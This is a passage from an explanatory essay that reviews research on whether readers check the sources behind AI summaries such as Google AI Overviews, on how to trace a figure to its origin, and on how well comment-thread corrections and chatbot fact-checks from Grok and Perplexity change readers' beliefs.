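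The 1% figure is probably a little low. The researchers counted only the next page a person visited, and only the first three sources in each overview. They also collected the result pages in April, after the searches, so some people may have seen different links from the ones on record. But even if the true rate were five times as high, people would still not click a source in 95% of visits.

Google tends to show overviews for longer queries and questions, so we can't tell from the log whether the overview itself puts people off clicking. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested this with a field experiment. In January 2026, they recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The rest had to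 use Google's chatbot-style AI Mode, which many of them abandoned or found ways around.

When a search triggered an AI overview, people who saw it clicked on outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose overview was hidden. When a search triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66), so the extension did not otherwise change behaviour. The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page. Hiding overviews did not change how satisfied people were with their searches, and over 95% of each group noticed no change or were unsure.

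People who see no overview usually have to open a page to get an answer, so their extra clicks may not have been attempts to check anything. But once they open the page, they see the figure in its original context, perhaps next to the sample size. People who read only the overview miss that context.

Clicks on cited pages are an unreliable measure of whether readers check an answer when they need to. A reader who doesn't click may have only wanted a shop's opening hours, or may have seen the same answer in the text under an ordinary search result. People also click for reasons other than checking, such as to buy a product the page reviews.

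Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Unlike most people in the browsing data, these students were supposed to be checking, yet they still rarely used the references. ChatGPT's references got the most use, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%, and no system exceeded 25% on either measure. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is too small to rank the systems.

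### Trusting a link without opening it

Links can make an answer more convincing even if nobody follows them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five.

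Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10%. Most ratings therefore came from people who did not know where the citations led.

For some participants, Ding and colleagues replaced the real addresses with random ones from other people's questions. They report in the abstract that citations raised trust even then, but the detailed results are less clear. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. After inspecting a random citation, people rated their trust in the answer at 7.55 on average, about the same as for answers without citations (7.73). People who inspected citations also trusted the answers less in general, perhaps because they were already doubtful or because of what they saw.

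It makes some sense to trust a human author's footnote without checking it, because an author who cites a page that doesn't support her claim risks embarrassment if a reader opens it. A language model has no reputation to lose. In this experiment, even the relevant citations were not the sources of the chatbot's answers, because the researchers found them by searching Google for the finished text.

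### Whether the cited pages support the claims

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model split these into 98,020 separate claims and compared each one with the text of the cited pages. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Most of these (7.0% of all claims) did not appear on any cited page. Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4% the cited pages contradicted each other. For example, according to one overview, the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but the cited pages describe a flight around the Moon that does not enter orbit.

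The true share for these queries may be lower because Xu and colleagues could not include cited pages on social media and video platforms. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts had also changed by the time the researchers collected the cited pages.

Unsupported claims seem to cluster in certain overviews. Overviews averaged about 13 claims. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, only about 22% of overviews would be fully supported (0.89^13 ≈ 0.22), but the researchers found that 42% were. Differences in the overviews' length may explain part of the gap. Still, a reader who finds one unsupported claim has a reason to check the others in the same overview.

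Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result for health questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, they put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. After correcting for their software's mistakes, they estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. Yet health was the best-supported topic in the study by Xu and colleagues, at 94.8%.

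Differences between the two studies could explain much of this gap. The health questions averaged 44 words and often described a patient's situation, while Xu and colleagues used whatever was trending. Agnoli and colleagues also judged longer statements, about seven per overview. A long statement with one unsupported detail may count as one failure, but the same statement split into four claims would count as three successes and one failure. Neither percentage is a general error rate for AI summaries.

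A claim can also lack support and still be true. Agnoli and colleagues had a language model grade the overviews against criteria written by doctors, and found no relation between an overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. Overviews with and without sources scored about the same on accuracy and completeness. This may be because the model writes the answer first and then looks for pages that match it.

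Better answers may not be easier to check. The Decoder reports that the company Oumi analyzed Google's AI Overviews before and after a change of model. Accuracy improved, but the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. A reader who opens such a link and doesn't find the figure learns only that this page doesn't support it, and has to look further to find out whether it is true.

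### How to trace a figure

1. **Isolate the claim.** Write down the number, what it counts, who or what it describes, and the date. A sentence with two numbers contains at least two claims.
2. **Open the cited page.** If there is no link, search for the subject and the kind of study that could have produced the number.
3. **Find the number.** Search the page for the digits, then for a rounded version, the number in words, and what remains when it is subtracted from 100%.
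4. **Compare the unit, date and population** with those in the summary.
5. **Go to the first source.** This is the work of whoever collected the data. Read the survey question or the description of the method there.
6. **Read laterally.** Leave the page and see what others have found on the same question, and who published the figure.

The fourth step catches errors that a quick look at the page would miss. Several different percentages correctly describe Agarwal and Sen's results. Overviews cut outside clicks from 0.61 to 0.38 per search, a fall of 38%, and hiding them raised clicks by about 60%. The share of searches without an outside click rose from 54% to 72% when people saw an overview, an increase of 18 percentage points, or 33%. A summary that turned the 33% into "33 percentage points" would nearly double the reported effect, and a reader who searched the paper for "33" would still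 find it.

Dates and populations matter just as much. Four of the studies in this section report how often Google shows an AI Overview:

| Study | Searches | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Everything 900 US adults searched for, March 2025 | 18% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Searches by paid volunteers on desktop computers, January and February 2026 | 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending queries, March and April 2026 | 13.7% |
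| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, September 2026 | 96.4% |

All four figures can be right, but an AI summary that described any of them as "the share of Google searches with an AI Overview" would misstate what that figure measures.

### An example: "92% of people never check AI answers"

AI Reliance Test's *92% of People Don't Verify AI Answers* (2026) is a web page that promotes a quiz about relying on AI. It claims that 92% of AI users "never fact-check the answers they receive".

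The page attributes the number to a 2025 report but gives no title, author or link, so the second step requires a search. It also calls the people who do check "the 8%", so the search can include 8% as well as 92%. *The Quiet Problem With AI*, a blog post on Exit78, cites a 2025 survey of web users, again without naming it, in which about 8% "consistently check" AI answers. According to the post, most respondents had run into significant problems with AI output.

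These details fit a survey by the trend-tracking website Exploding Topics. Martin (2025), in *The AI Trust Gap*, reports that 7.71% of respondents always follow the links in Google's AI Overviews, and that 71% had come across a significant mistake in one. Subtracting 7.71% from 100% leaves 92.29%, which is probably where the claim began, although nobody can be certain because the later page doesn't name its report.

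| | The claim | The survey |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People who use AI tools | About 1,000 US adults who had noticed more AI-generated content |
| Activity | Checking AI answers | Following links in Google's AI Overviews |
| Frequency | 92% never | 8% always, 11% usually, more than 40% rarely or never |

The claim's worst mistake is turning "not always" into "never". The 92% includes people who follow the links nine times out of ten. The share of respondents who never follow them must be far lower, since at least 18% always or usually do and others sometimes do. The claim also treats following links as the same thing as checking, but people can check an answer in a book, or follow a link without comparing anything.

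Martin's article gives the results but not the exact wording of the question, so it is unclear whether respondents were thinking of every overview they saw or only those that mattered to them.

Even the 8% figure looks doubtful, because 63% of the people who said they always follow the links also said they always trust AI Overviews, compared with 8.5% of all respondents. Following links may make people trust AI Overviews more, but some respondents may have picked the strongest answer to every question.

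Reading laterally shows that Exploding Topics belongs to Semrush, which sells software that tracks how often AI systems mention a brand, so it may have an interest in the results. That doesn't discredit the survey, but it is a reason to look for others. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) asked people who had seen AI answers in their search results, and the Social Science Research Council reports the survey's figure for those who rarely or never click. The companies F-Secure (2026) and Clear Spark Digital (*Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, 2026) have also published surveys.

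| Survey | Activity | Most frequent | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | Following links in AI Overviews | 8% always | More than 40% |
| Reuters Institute | Clicking links in AI search answers | 33% always or often | 28% |
| F-Secure | Checking chatbot answers | 30% regularly | 36% |
| Clear Spark Digital | Verifying information from AI | 17% always | – |

None of them comes close to 92% for "never". But people probably overstate how often they click. Suppose the third of people who told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click did so on only one overview in ten, and nobody else ever clicked. The overall rate would then be about 3%, if everyone sees the same number of overviews. That is three times the rate Chapekis and colleagues recorded, although the two studies cover different countries and months.

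A correct version of the claim would be, "In a 2025 survey of about 1,000 US adults, 8% said they always follow the links in Google's AI Overviews, and more than 40% said they rarely or never do." The incorrect version may have spread because it is shorter and more alarming.

### When checking misleads

Searching online can make a false claim more convincing. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett et al., 2024) reports five experiments in which people judged recent news articles. In the first, people encouraged to search online were 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true than people who were not. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sites.

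A new false story has often spread before any reliable outlet has written about it, so a search may find only pages that repeat it. Searching for the exact headline makes this worse, because pages with the same wording tend to repeat the same error. Likewise, someone who searches for "92% never check AI answers" will probably find more pages with that figure and may take them for independent confirmation. A search for "survey how often people click sources in AI Overviews" is more likely to find the relevant study, because it describes the study without assuming a result.

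Aslett and colleagues studied news articles, so the 19% doesn't apply to a figure from a paper that anyone can open. The risk of being misled is greatest when a search turns up several pages that mention the claim but not its original source. This may also help explain why Yazan and colleagues found that people who opened more non-AI pages were no more accurate.

Checking with a chatbot carries a different risk, which is that people may get worse at judging news on their own. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people at MIT's Media Lab over four weeks. In each of three phases, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that searched the web, and then judged new ones without help. They did 21% better with the chatbot. But in the last week, they did 15.3% worse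 than at the start on the new items they judged without help.

Participants' unaided judgements before each discussion did not change significantly over the month. The decline therefore appeared only immediately after people had used the chatbot, which fits temporary reliance on it at least as well as a lasting loss of skill. All the participants used the chatbot, so fatigue or boredom could also have contributed. Each unaided test included only four new items. The researchers had also removed the six items that the system got wrong in earlier testing, so the study shows what may happen when people rely on a chatbot that is nearly always right, but provides little evidence about one that misleads them.

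### Teaching lateral reading

The idea of lateral reading comes from observing professionals. Wineburg and McGrew (2019), in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, watched fact-checkers, historians and Stanford students evaluate unfamiliar websites. The fact-checkers soon left each site to find out what others said about it, and they reached sounder conclusions faster. Many of the historians and students stayed on the site and judged it by features its owner controlled, such as the design or an official-looking name.

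Schools can teach students to check online sources. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested six 50-minute lessons in the government classes of an American school district. The 271 students who took the lessons improved more at judging online sources than the 228 students in comparable classes who did not. The researchers matched the classes instead of assigning students at random, so differences between teachers or schools could account for part of the gain.

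Shorter advice helps in some cases. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments with 5,387 people. A pop-up that recommended fact-checkers' techniques made people use them more, but it improved their accuracy only when they didn't already know the source. Paying people for correct judgements improved accuracy more generally. Payment had little effect on how well people spotted errors like the one about Moses and the Ark, perhaps because they had only their memories to rely on, whereas participants in these two experiments could look things up.

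These trials involved websites and posts, whose publishers the reader can investigate. Researching Google or OpenAI reveals almost nothing about a particular figure in an AI summary, so the reader has to apply the method to the page the figure came from or, if there is no such page, to the claim itself.

### Showing the relevant passage

Software can shorten the search through a long source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details that an AI system had apparently extracted from three articles on wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had planted errors in about 30% of the details. One group got the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the detail. A third read a language model's explanation of why the detail was right, though some explanations described the detail as wrong.

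People took 46 seconds per answer with the full article, 33 with the paragraphs and 25 with the explanation. Overall accuracy was 86%, 83% and 81% respectively, and the differences were not statistically reliable. But people with the explanation accepted 87% of all answers, although only about 70% were right, and they missed far more of the errors.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how many. Let A be the share of answers people accept, C the share they judge correctly, and w the share of wrong answers they accept. If 30% of the answers are wrong, then

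w = (A − C + 0.3) / 0.6

The first two rows below come from this calculation. The last two apply the same rates to 100 answers, only 5 of which are wrong.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Errors caught, out of 5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 95 | 9 | 15 | 2 |

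With the paragraphs, people caught about twice as many errors as with the explanation, but they also rejected more right answers. Some answers drew on several parts of an article, and three paragraphs may not have contained everything needed to confirm them. When an AI system is usually right, a reader who can't confirm a figure from an excerpt should therefore open the full source before rejecting the figure.

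The experiment doesn't show how many people would open the paragraphs on their own, because Irons and colleagues excluded those who hardly used the material. A designer could combine the excerpts with a button that readers must click before going on, like the one Liao and Sundar tested. The model that wrote the explanations was instructed to justify the answer. Explanations that gave arguments for both sides might have done less harm.

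A reader without such a tool can ask the chatbot for the exact sentence behind the figure, as Illingworth advises, and search the source for a few consecutive words of that sentence. If the words are there, she can read the surrounding paragraph in less than a minute. If they aren't, she has to search for the number itself.

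## Reading the comments: who sees a correction and who believes it

Few readers trace a figure to its source, but one who does can post what she found in the comments so that others don't have to look it up. In *Expert organizations can be effective in correcting health misinformation on social media*, Vraga (2017) hopes that social media users will change their own views after seeing someone correct another user, which she calls "observational correction."

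For that to happen, a reader has to open the comments, notice the correction there and believe it. Let r be the share of the audience who open the comments, n the share of those who notice the correction, and e the average change in belief among people who notice it. The average change across the whole audience is then

r × n × e

Nearly all experiments on corrections measure only e. The researchers put the correction on the participant's screen, usually right under the false post, so r is 1 and n is close to 1. Their results show how a correction affects people who see it, who may be a small part of the audience.

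### Opening the comments

Platforms can count how many people open the comments under a post, but they rarely publish the numbers. X, formerly Twitter, gives a partial measure by counting impressions (the number of times a post has appeared on a screen) for replies as well as posts. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 replies that X's AI assistant, Grok, posted in public threads between March and May 2025. The median reply had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies of its own.

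That is a tiny audience, and some of the 44 impressions probably came from the person who asked the question. But this is only a rough guide to r, because people may skip an AI system's replies more readily than a human's, and the median doesn't show how many people saw the original posts. A few replies under very popular posts presumably reached far more people.

Corrections also arrive late. In this sample, the median request for Grok to verify a post came six hours after the post appeared. Grok usually answered within three minutes, but anyone who had already read the post and moved on would have missed the answer. A human commenter who first has to find and read a paper may take even longer.

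A correction's position among the comments probably matters a good deal too. Platforms often sort comments partly by likes and replies, and show only the top few until the reader asks for more. A correction posted six hours late has had less time to collect likes than earlier comments, so it may appear below them. In an eye-tracking study by Allawati and colleagues, people spent four times as long on the visible part of a search page as on the part they had to scroll to. Comment threads may differ, though, and none of the experiments below placed the same correction first for some readers and tenth for others.

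### Noticing the correction

Kohout, Kruikemeier and Bakker, in *An eye tracking study on emotional social media comments*, tracked the eyes of 155 people as they read comments with different emotional tones. Ellwood (2022), in *Eye-tracking study suggests that negative comments on social media are more attention-grabbing*, reports that people paid more attention to negative comments than to positive ones. This may help readers notice corrections, most of which are negative, but it helps them notice angry, mistaken comments just as much.

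A comment can attract attention without persuading people. In a small eye-tracking experiment on false claims about HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancers, a humorous correction drew more attention to its image than a serious one. But the serious correction reduced false beliefs more, because people found it more credible. In the formula, humour may raise n and lower e.

People may also look mainly for comments that fit their existing attitudes and habits. Chen (2025) argues that researchers have largely overlooked this, and that it may explain why comments seem to change attitudes so little. If Chen is right, the people who most need a correction may be the least likely to look at it. Chen's experiment tracked people's eyes as they watched a YouTube video with false claims about sunscreen, alongside live comments that either supported or opposed using sunscreen.

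### One user, a health agency, or both

Much of the research on observational correction began with the Zika virus. *Using Expert Sources to Correct Health Misinformation in Social Media* (Vraga and Bode, 2017) describes an experiment with undergraduates in autumn 2016. The students saw an imitation Twitter feed in which a stranger shared a USA Today story that wrongly blamed the Zika outbreak on genetically modified mosquitoes. Some students then saw another user correct it, some saw a correction from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and some saw both. A control group saw a feed that did not mention Zika. All the students gave their views on the cause of the outbreak before and after seeing the feed.

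The single user's correction did not reduce false beliefs compared with the control group, but the CDC's did. The CDC reduced them further when it replied after the user. When the user replied after the CDC, the second correction added nothing and confused some students who had not believed the story. Vraga suspects that they remembered a correction from an ordinary user and weighed it against USA Today's good reputation. She advises people to post corrections with links to expert sources, but to stop once an expert organisation has replied.

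This result may understate how well corrections from anyone other than a health agency work, because the control group never saw the false story. If the story made students more likely to blame the mosquitoes and the user's correction exactly reversed that change, the experiment would still have recorded no effect. For a reader who has already seen a false figure, the more useful comparison is with people who saw the same figure without a correction.

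Vraga notes from earlier research that two users may also succeed in correcting a rumour where one fails. *See Something, Say Something* (Bode and Vraga, 2018) tested corrections of the mosquito rumour in an imitation Facebook feed, where either other users or an algorithm supplied news stories with the correct information. People believed the rumour less when others had flagged it as false.

### Source, number, tone, length and links

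Later studies varied the correction itself, and most variations made surprisingly little difference.

A meta-analysis found that corrections from experts worked better than corrections from other people. But the studies it combined also differed in other ways, and experiments that change only the name on the correction tend to find a smaller difference. In one, corrections from the World Health Organization and from anonymous Facebook users had similar effects.

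Between July 2022 and February 2023, researchers tested whether the effect of objections in comments depended on their number, their likes or links to fact-checks. The 6,621 participants, from the UK, Italy and Germany, each judged nine posts on subjects such as health, climate change and technology, using a four-point scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate". Some posts had no comments, and others had objections, many without evidence (one was "Well, this is a blatant lie"). In nearly every version, the objections lowered the ratings of false posts, by 0.10 to 0.16 points. In the UK, an objection with 100 to 200 likes had about the same effect as one with at most 15. In Italy and Germany, several objections did not consistently lower ratings more than one did. A link to a fact-checking website made no consistent difference in any of the three countries.

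Confidence and detail don't seem to matter much either. *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (2021) reports an experiment with 2,228 people who had said they would share a false story. Each then received a correction that was either direct or hedged, with a simple or a detailed explanation. Neither choice made much difference to whether they replied or accepted the information. However, these people were being corrected themselves, and observers have less to defend. Researchers who have studied tone advise people to correct others in whatever tone comes naturally, as long as they supply facts.

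A link is still useful, mainly to readers who open it and to later commenters who wonder whether the first one was right. But a commenter with little time probably shouldn't spend most of it polishing her sentences.

### Brazil, India and the UK

*The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier, smaller test, run in March 2021 with 1,000 people in each of three countries. Participants saw nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. One group saw no corrections. The second group saw short user comments debunking four of the false posts. The third group saw such comments with a preview of a news organisation's fact check, including its headline. Participants rated each claim from 0 (not at all accurate) to 3 (very accurate).

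The table shows how much the comments changed the ratings. The last column is an estimate of the average rating without a correction, calculated from the published changes.

| | Comment alone | Comment with fact-check link | Rating with no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | −0.01 (−1.2%) | −0.07 (−8.2%) | about 0.85 |
| Brazil | −0.08 (−5.7%) | −0.10 (−6.9%) | about 1.4 |
| India | −0.08 (−5.0%) | −0.16 (−10.8%) | about 1.5 |

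Only the result for comments with a link in India is statistically reliable. Across the three countries, adding the link lowered ratings by a further 0.05 points, which could easily be chance. Participants could not click on the link, so a working one might have a larger effect. The effects on willingness to share the posts were similar. In the UK, willingness fell by 1.8% to 8.4%, but this was not reliable either.

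A comment with a link lowered belief by 8.2% in the UK and by 6.9% in Brazil, yet the fall in points was larger in Brazil. British participants hardly believed the false posts to begin with, so a tiny change was a larger share of their belief. Their low initial belief also limited what any correction could have achieved in the UK, because someone who already rates a claim as "not at all accurate" can't go lower.

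### Why the estimates differ

Altay and colleagues conclude that user corrections have small and inconsistent effects, while the researchers who tested 6,621 Europeans call them effective. Yet the two projects found effects of similar size, mostly between 0.07 and 0.16 points on a four-point scale, or roughly 2% to 5% of the scale's range.

The European experiments could detect such effects more reliably. They had about twice as many participants per country, and each participant saw some posts with objections and some without, so the researchers could compare the same person's responses to both. Altay and colleagues assigned each person to a single condition, so differences between trusting and sceptical people added noise. When Altay and colleagues used a simpler statistical method, the effects stayed the same size but three of the results for Brazil became reliable.

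The UK estimates differ, at 0.10 to 0.13 points in the European experiments and 0.01 to 0.07 in Altay and colleagues' study. The subject matter may explain the difference. By March 2021, British people had been hearing about COVID-19 misinformation for a year, while the later experiment covered a wider range of topics, on which they may have had fewer settled opinions.

Prior belief probably explains part of the variation within studies too. Vraga and Bode found that corrections worked best on people who had believed the mosquito story most. A made-up figure from a specialist paper should therefore be easy to correct, because few readers already have an opinion about it. But the false posts in these experiments were often the kind people have learned to distrust, unlike a sober sentence about poetry and memory. None of the experiments tested corrections to a figure from an AI summary, so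 it's hard to know which consideration matters more.

All of them probably overstate what happens in an ordinary feed because, as Altay and colleagues point out, asking people about accuracy makes them think about it.

### The average change across an audience

Suppose that 20% of the people who see a post open the comments, and half of those notice the correction. Both numbers are assumptions, since nobody has published good measurements of either. They imply that 10% of the audience see the correction. If it lowers their belief by 0.12 points, a typical value in the European experiments, the average change across the audience is

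0.20 × 0.50 × 0.12 = 0.012 points

A change of 0.012 points corresponds to 12 in every 1,000 readers changing their minds, if each moves by one step, for example from "somewhat accurate" to "not very accurate". The table shows the same calculation for other assumed audiences and for a low and a high effect from the experiments.

| Share of readers who see the correction (assumed) | Effect of 0.07 | Effect of 0.12 | Effect of 0.16 |
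|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in an experiment | 70 | 120 | 160 |
| 50% | 35 | 60 | 80 |
| 10% | 7 | 12 | 16 |
| 1% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

*Readers per 1,000 who move one step towards disbelief*

The share of readers who see a correction matters far more than its wording. The strongest measured effect is roughly twice the weakest, but moving a correction from a place where 1% of readers see it to one where half do multiplies its total effect by 50. So a commenter should post early, reply to the original post rather than to someone deep in the thread, and ask the author to pin the comment or, better, to fix the figure itself. Platforms have more control than commenters because they decide what appears next to a post. X, for example, puts Community Notes, which users write and rate, directly under the post.

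The calculation also assumes that readers who open the comments respond like the average participant in an experiment. If they open the comments because they already have doubts, a correction can reduce their belief by less, and the true average is lower.

This lowers the earlier estimate that a $1 check could save a thousand train passengers $80, which assumed that the result reached and convinced all of them. If only 10% see the comment and 12% of those drop the claim about lunchtime walks, the check saves about 96 cents, slightly less than it costs. Checking is still worth the money when the audience is larger or the readers have more to lose. A check by an author with 100,000 readers would save many times what it costs.

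### When the comment is wrong

A miscorrection is a comment that wrongly calls a true claim false. The European experiments also tested miscorrections by putting them under true news posts. The table compares the effects on accuracy ratings.

| Country | Objections under the post | False posts | True posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | One, with up to 15 likes | −0.10 | −0.05 (not reliable) |
| | One, with 100 to 200 likes | −0.13 | −0.17 |
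| | One, with 100 to 200 likes and a link | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Italy | One | Not reliable | −0.08 |
| | Several | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| | One, with a link | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Germany | One | −0.10 | Not tested |
| | Several | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| | Several, one with a link | −0.16 | −0.13 |

Objections lowered readers' ratings of true posts about as much as their ratings of false ones, with no reliable difference between the two. In Germany, some of the true posts displayed the name of the news outlet behind them, but readers still rated them 0.10 points lower when commenters objected. The links under true posts led to websites that supported the mistaken objection, so a link did not guarantee that an objection was correct.

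If readers respond equally to right and wrong objections, the comments improve their beliefs on average only when most of the objections are right. That is hard to achieve when most claims are true. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 figures are false, and commenters object to half of the false figures and 4% of the true ones. They post 25 correct objections and 38 wrong ones, so about 60% of the objections are wrong even though each commenter may be quite careful.

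A comment can also replace a correct figure with a false one. Anspach and Carlson (2018), in *What to Believe?*, tested this with a Yahoo News article about a poll in which 36% of Americans approved of President Trump. They assigned 954 online workers to read the full article, to see only its Facebook preview, or to see the preview with a comment from the stranger who shared it. The comment claimed either that the pollsters had asked too many Democrats and the correct rating was 49%, or that they had asked too many Republicans and it was 23%. A second stranger agreed with the comment. The preview always contained the true figure.

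Afterwards, participants chose Trump's approval rating from a list. Of those who had seen only the preview, 85% chose the figure in the article. About half chose it when the comment claimed 49%, and just over a third when the comment claimed 23%. Most people who had seen a comment also repeated its invented explanation of what was wrong with the poll.

People chose the false figure even though they recognised the comments as partisan and trusted the commenters less than they trusted the journalist. Party loyalty doesn't explain this, because they chose the false figure no more often when it suited their own side (47%) than when it didn't (56%). Anspach and Carlson suggest that many readers thought the comment added information from the full article and did not notice that it contradicted the preview.

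This effect looks much larger than a tenth of a point on a scale, but the two measures are not comparable. Participants chose a number moments after reading two, and some may have picked the one they remembered best. The comment also appeared above the preview, where it was hard to miss, whereas most corrections appear below a post. Even so, this experiment is the closest of these to the case of an AI-written figure, because readers had to choose between a stranger's number and a published one without knowing enough to tell which was right.

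To see how often this happens outside an experiment, Anspach and Carlson examined 1,887 public Facebook posts that shared one of five news articles about the poll. The sharers had added a comment to 397 of them, and 66 of those comments misrepresented the poll (16.6% of the comments, or 3.5% of all the posts). Trump had repeatedly attacked polls in public, so the share may be lower for less contentious subjects.

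### Telling a good correction from a bad one

Readers don't seem to be good at telling right corrections from wrong ones, and being thoughtful may not help. In the European experiments, people who did well on a test of questions with tempting wrong answers responded to objections in much the same way as everyone else, whether the post was true or false. In *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, analytic and open-minded people were more willing to accept a correction, but all the corrections in that experiment were right, so it doesn't show whether these people would also be more willing to accept a wrong one.

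Readers probably can't do better from the comment alone. If someone replies to Claude's claim about poetry with "That's false, the study never measured memory", a reader who hasn't opened the paper has two confident statements and no way to tell which is right. She may believe the second because it came later and seems to respond to the first. The European researchers think something like this explains their results, since a short denial worked about as well as a documented one.

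She can treat the comment as a reason to check and use its details to decide where to look. She can verify "The study is qualitative, and page 1 lists this as a keyword" in a minute, whereas "This has been debunked" gives her no source to check. A commenter who wants to convince careful readers should therefore name the source, quote the sentence that settles the matter, and give the correct figure if there is one. These details let readers who do check tell a correction from a miscorrection, though the experiments give little reason to expect that they will persuade more people at first sight.

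People who doubt a post are often wrong about it too. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied posts on X that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. Grok makes mistakes, but the share was almost the same (50.2%) in a sample rated by a second AI system, Perplexity. About a quarter of the requests were rhetorical or contained no question, and excluding them raised the share slightly. If these ratings are roughly right, a post that somebody has publicly doubted is about as likely to be accurate as not, and a thread containing only objections will miss half of what doubtful readers need to know.

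### Asking Grok under the post

On X, anyone can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?", and Grok answers publicly below. According to Indicator's *Grok is this true*, this was the most common message to Grok in the six months after its integration into X. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, which was 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, which covered all languages, about 18% of requests to Grok asked for verification, and 77% of users called on it only once.

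This removes one obstacle to correcting posts in comments, since nobody has to find an expert or wait for one. But the answer is also AI-written and can contain the same kinds of error as the post it is meant to check.

In Renault and colleagues' sample of 100 posts, Grok's replies on X agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, but the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren cite newer figures from the same team, based on 188 posts, in which Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. On that evidence, Grok 3 agreed with a professional about as often as another professional did. In the first sample, the versions of Grok that developers can use directly did better than the bot on X, so the public replies may not have shown the best that the technology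 could do. Newer models have since replaced Grok 3.

The two bots also often disagreed with each other. When both rated the same post, they gave the same verdict 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases one rated it true and the other false, and the remaining disagreements were milder.

Breaking news is harder for bots to check because reliable reports may not exist yet. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verdicts on footage from the war. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* describes miscorrections in which Grok wrongly dismissed genuine photographs as recycled. The article also quotes Alex Mahadevan, who teaches people to read laterally and says users do the opposite when they ask the platform's own chatbot.

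### Whether AI fact-checks change minds

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) tested whether fact-checks from ChatGPT help people judge political headlines. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not make people reliably better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did. One reason was that people believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labelled them false.

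Newer systems have done better. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew that it came from Perplexity.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, looked at political bias more closely. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT 5.1, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Each searched only news sites that shared its leaning and argued from that side. The 705 American participants rated their trust in political headlines, questioned a chatbot about them and then rated them again. In one experiment participants used both chatbots in turn, and in the other they chose one.

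Both chatbots shifted trust in the right direction when their answers were correct, even among people with opposing politics. Politics mattered mainly for true headlines that participants considered distant from their own views. If a chatbot they also saw as distant confirmed such a headline, their trust rose less. For false headlines, the chatbot's perceived politics made no difference.

But wrong and inconclusive answers also shifted trust. Here again, people responded to the verdict without being able to judge whether it was right. Participants had to question the chatbot before they could continue, so this experiment, like those on human comments, measures e but not r or n. They also asked the questions themselves, which may make an answer more convincing than one found in somebody else's thread.

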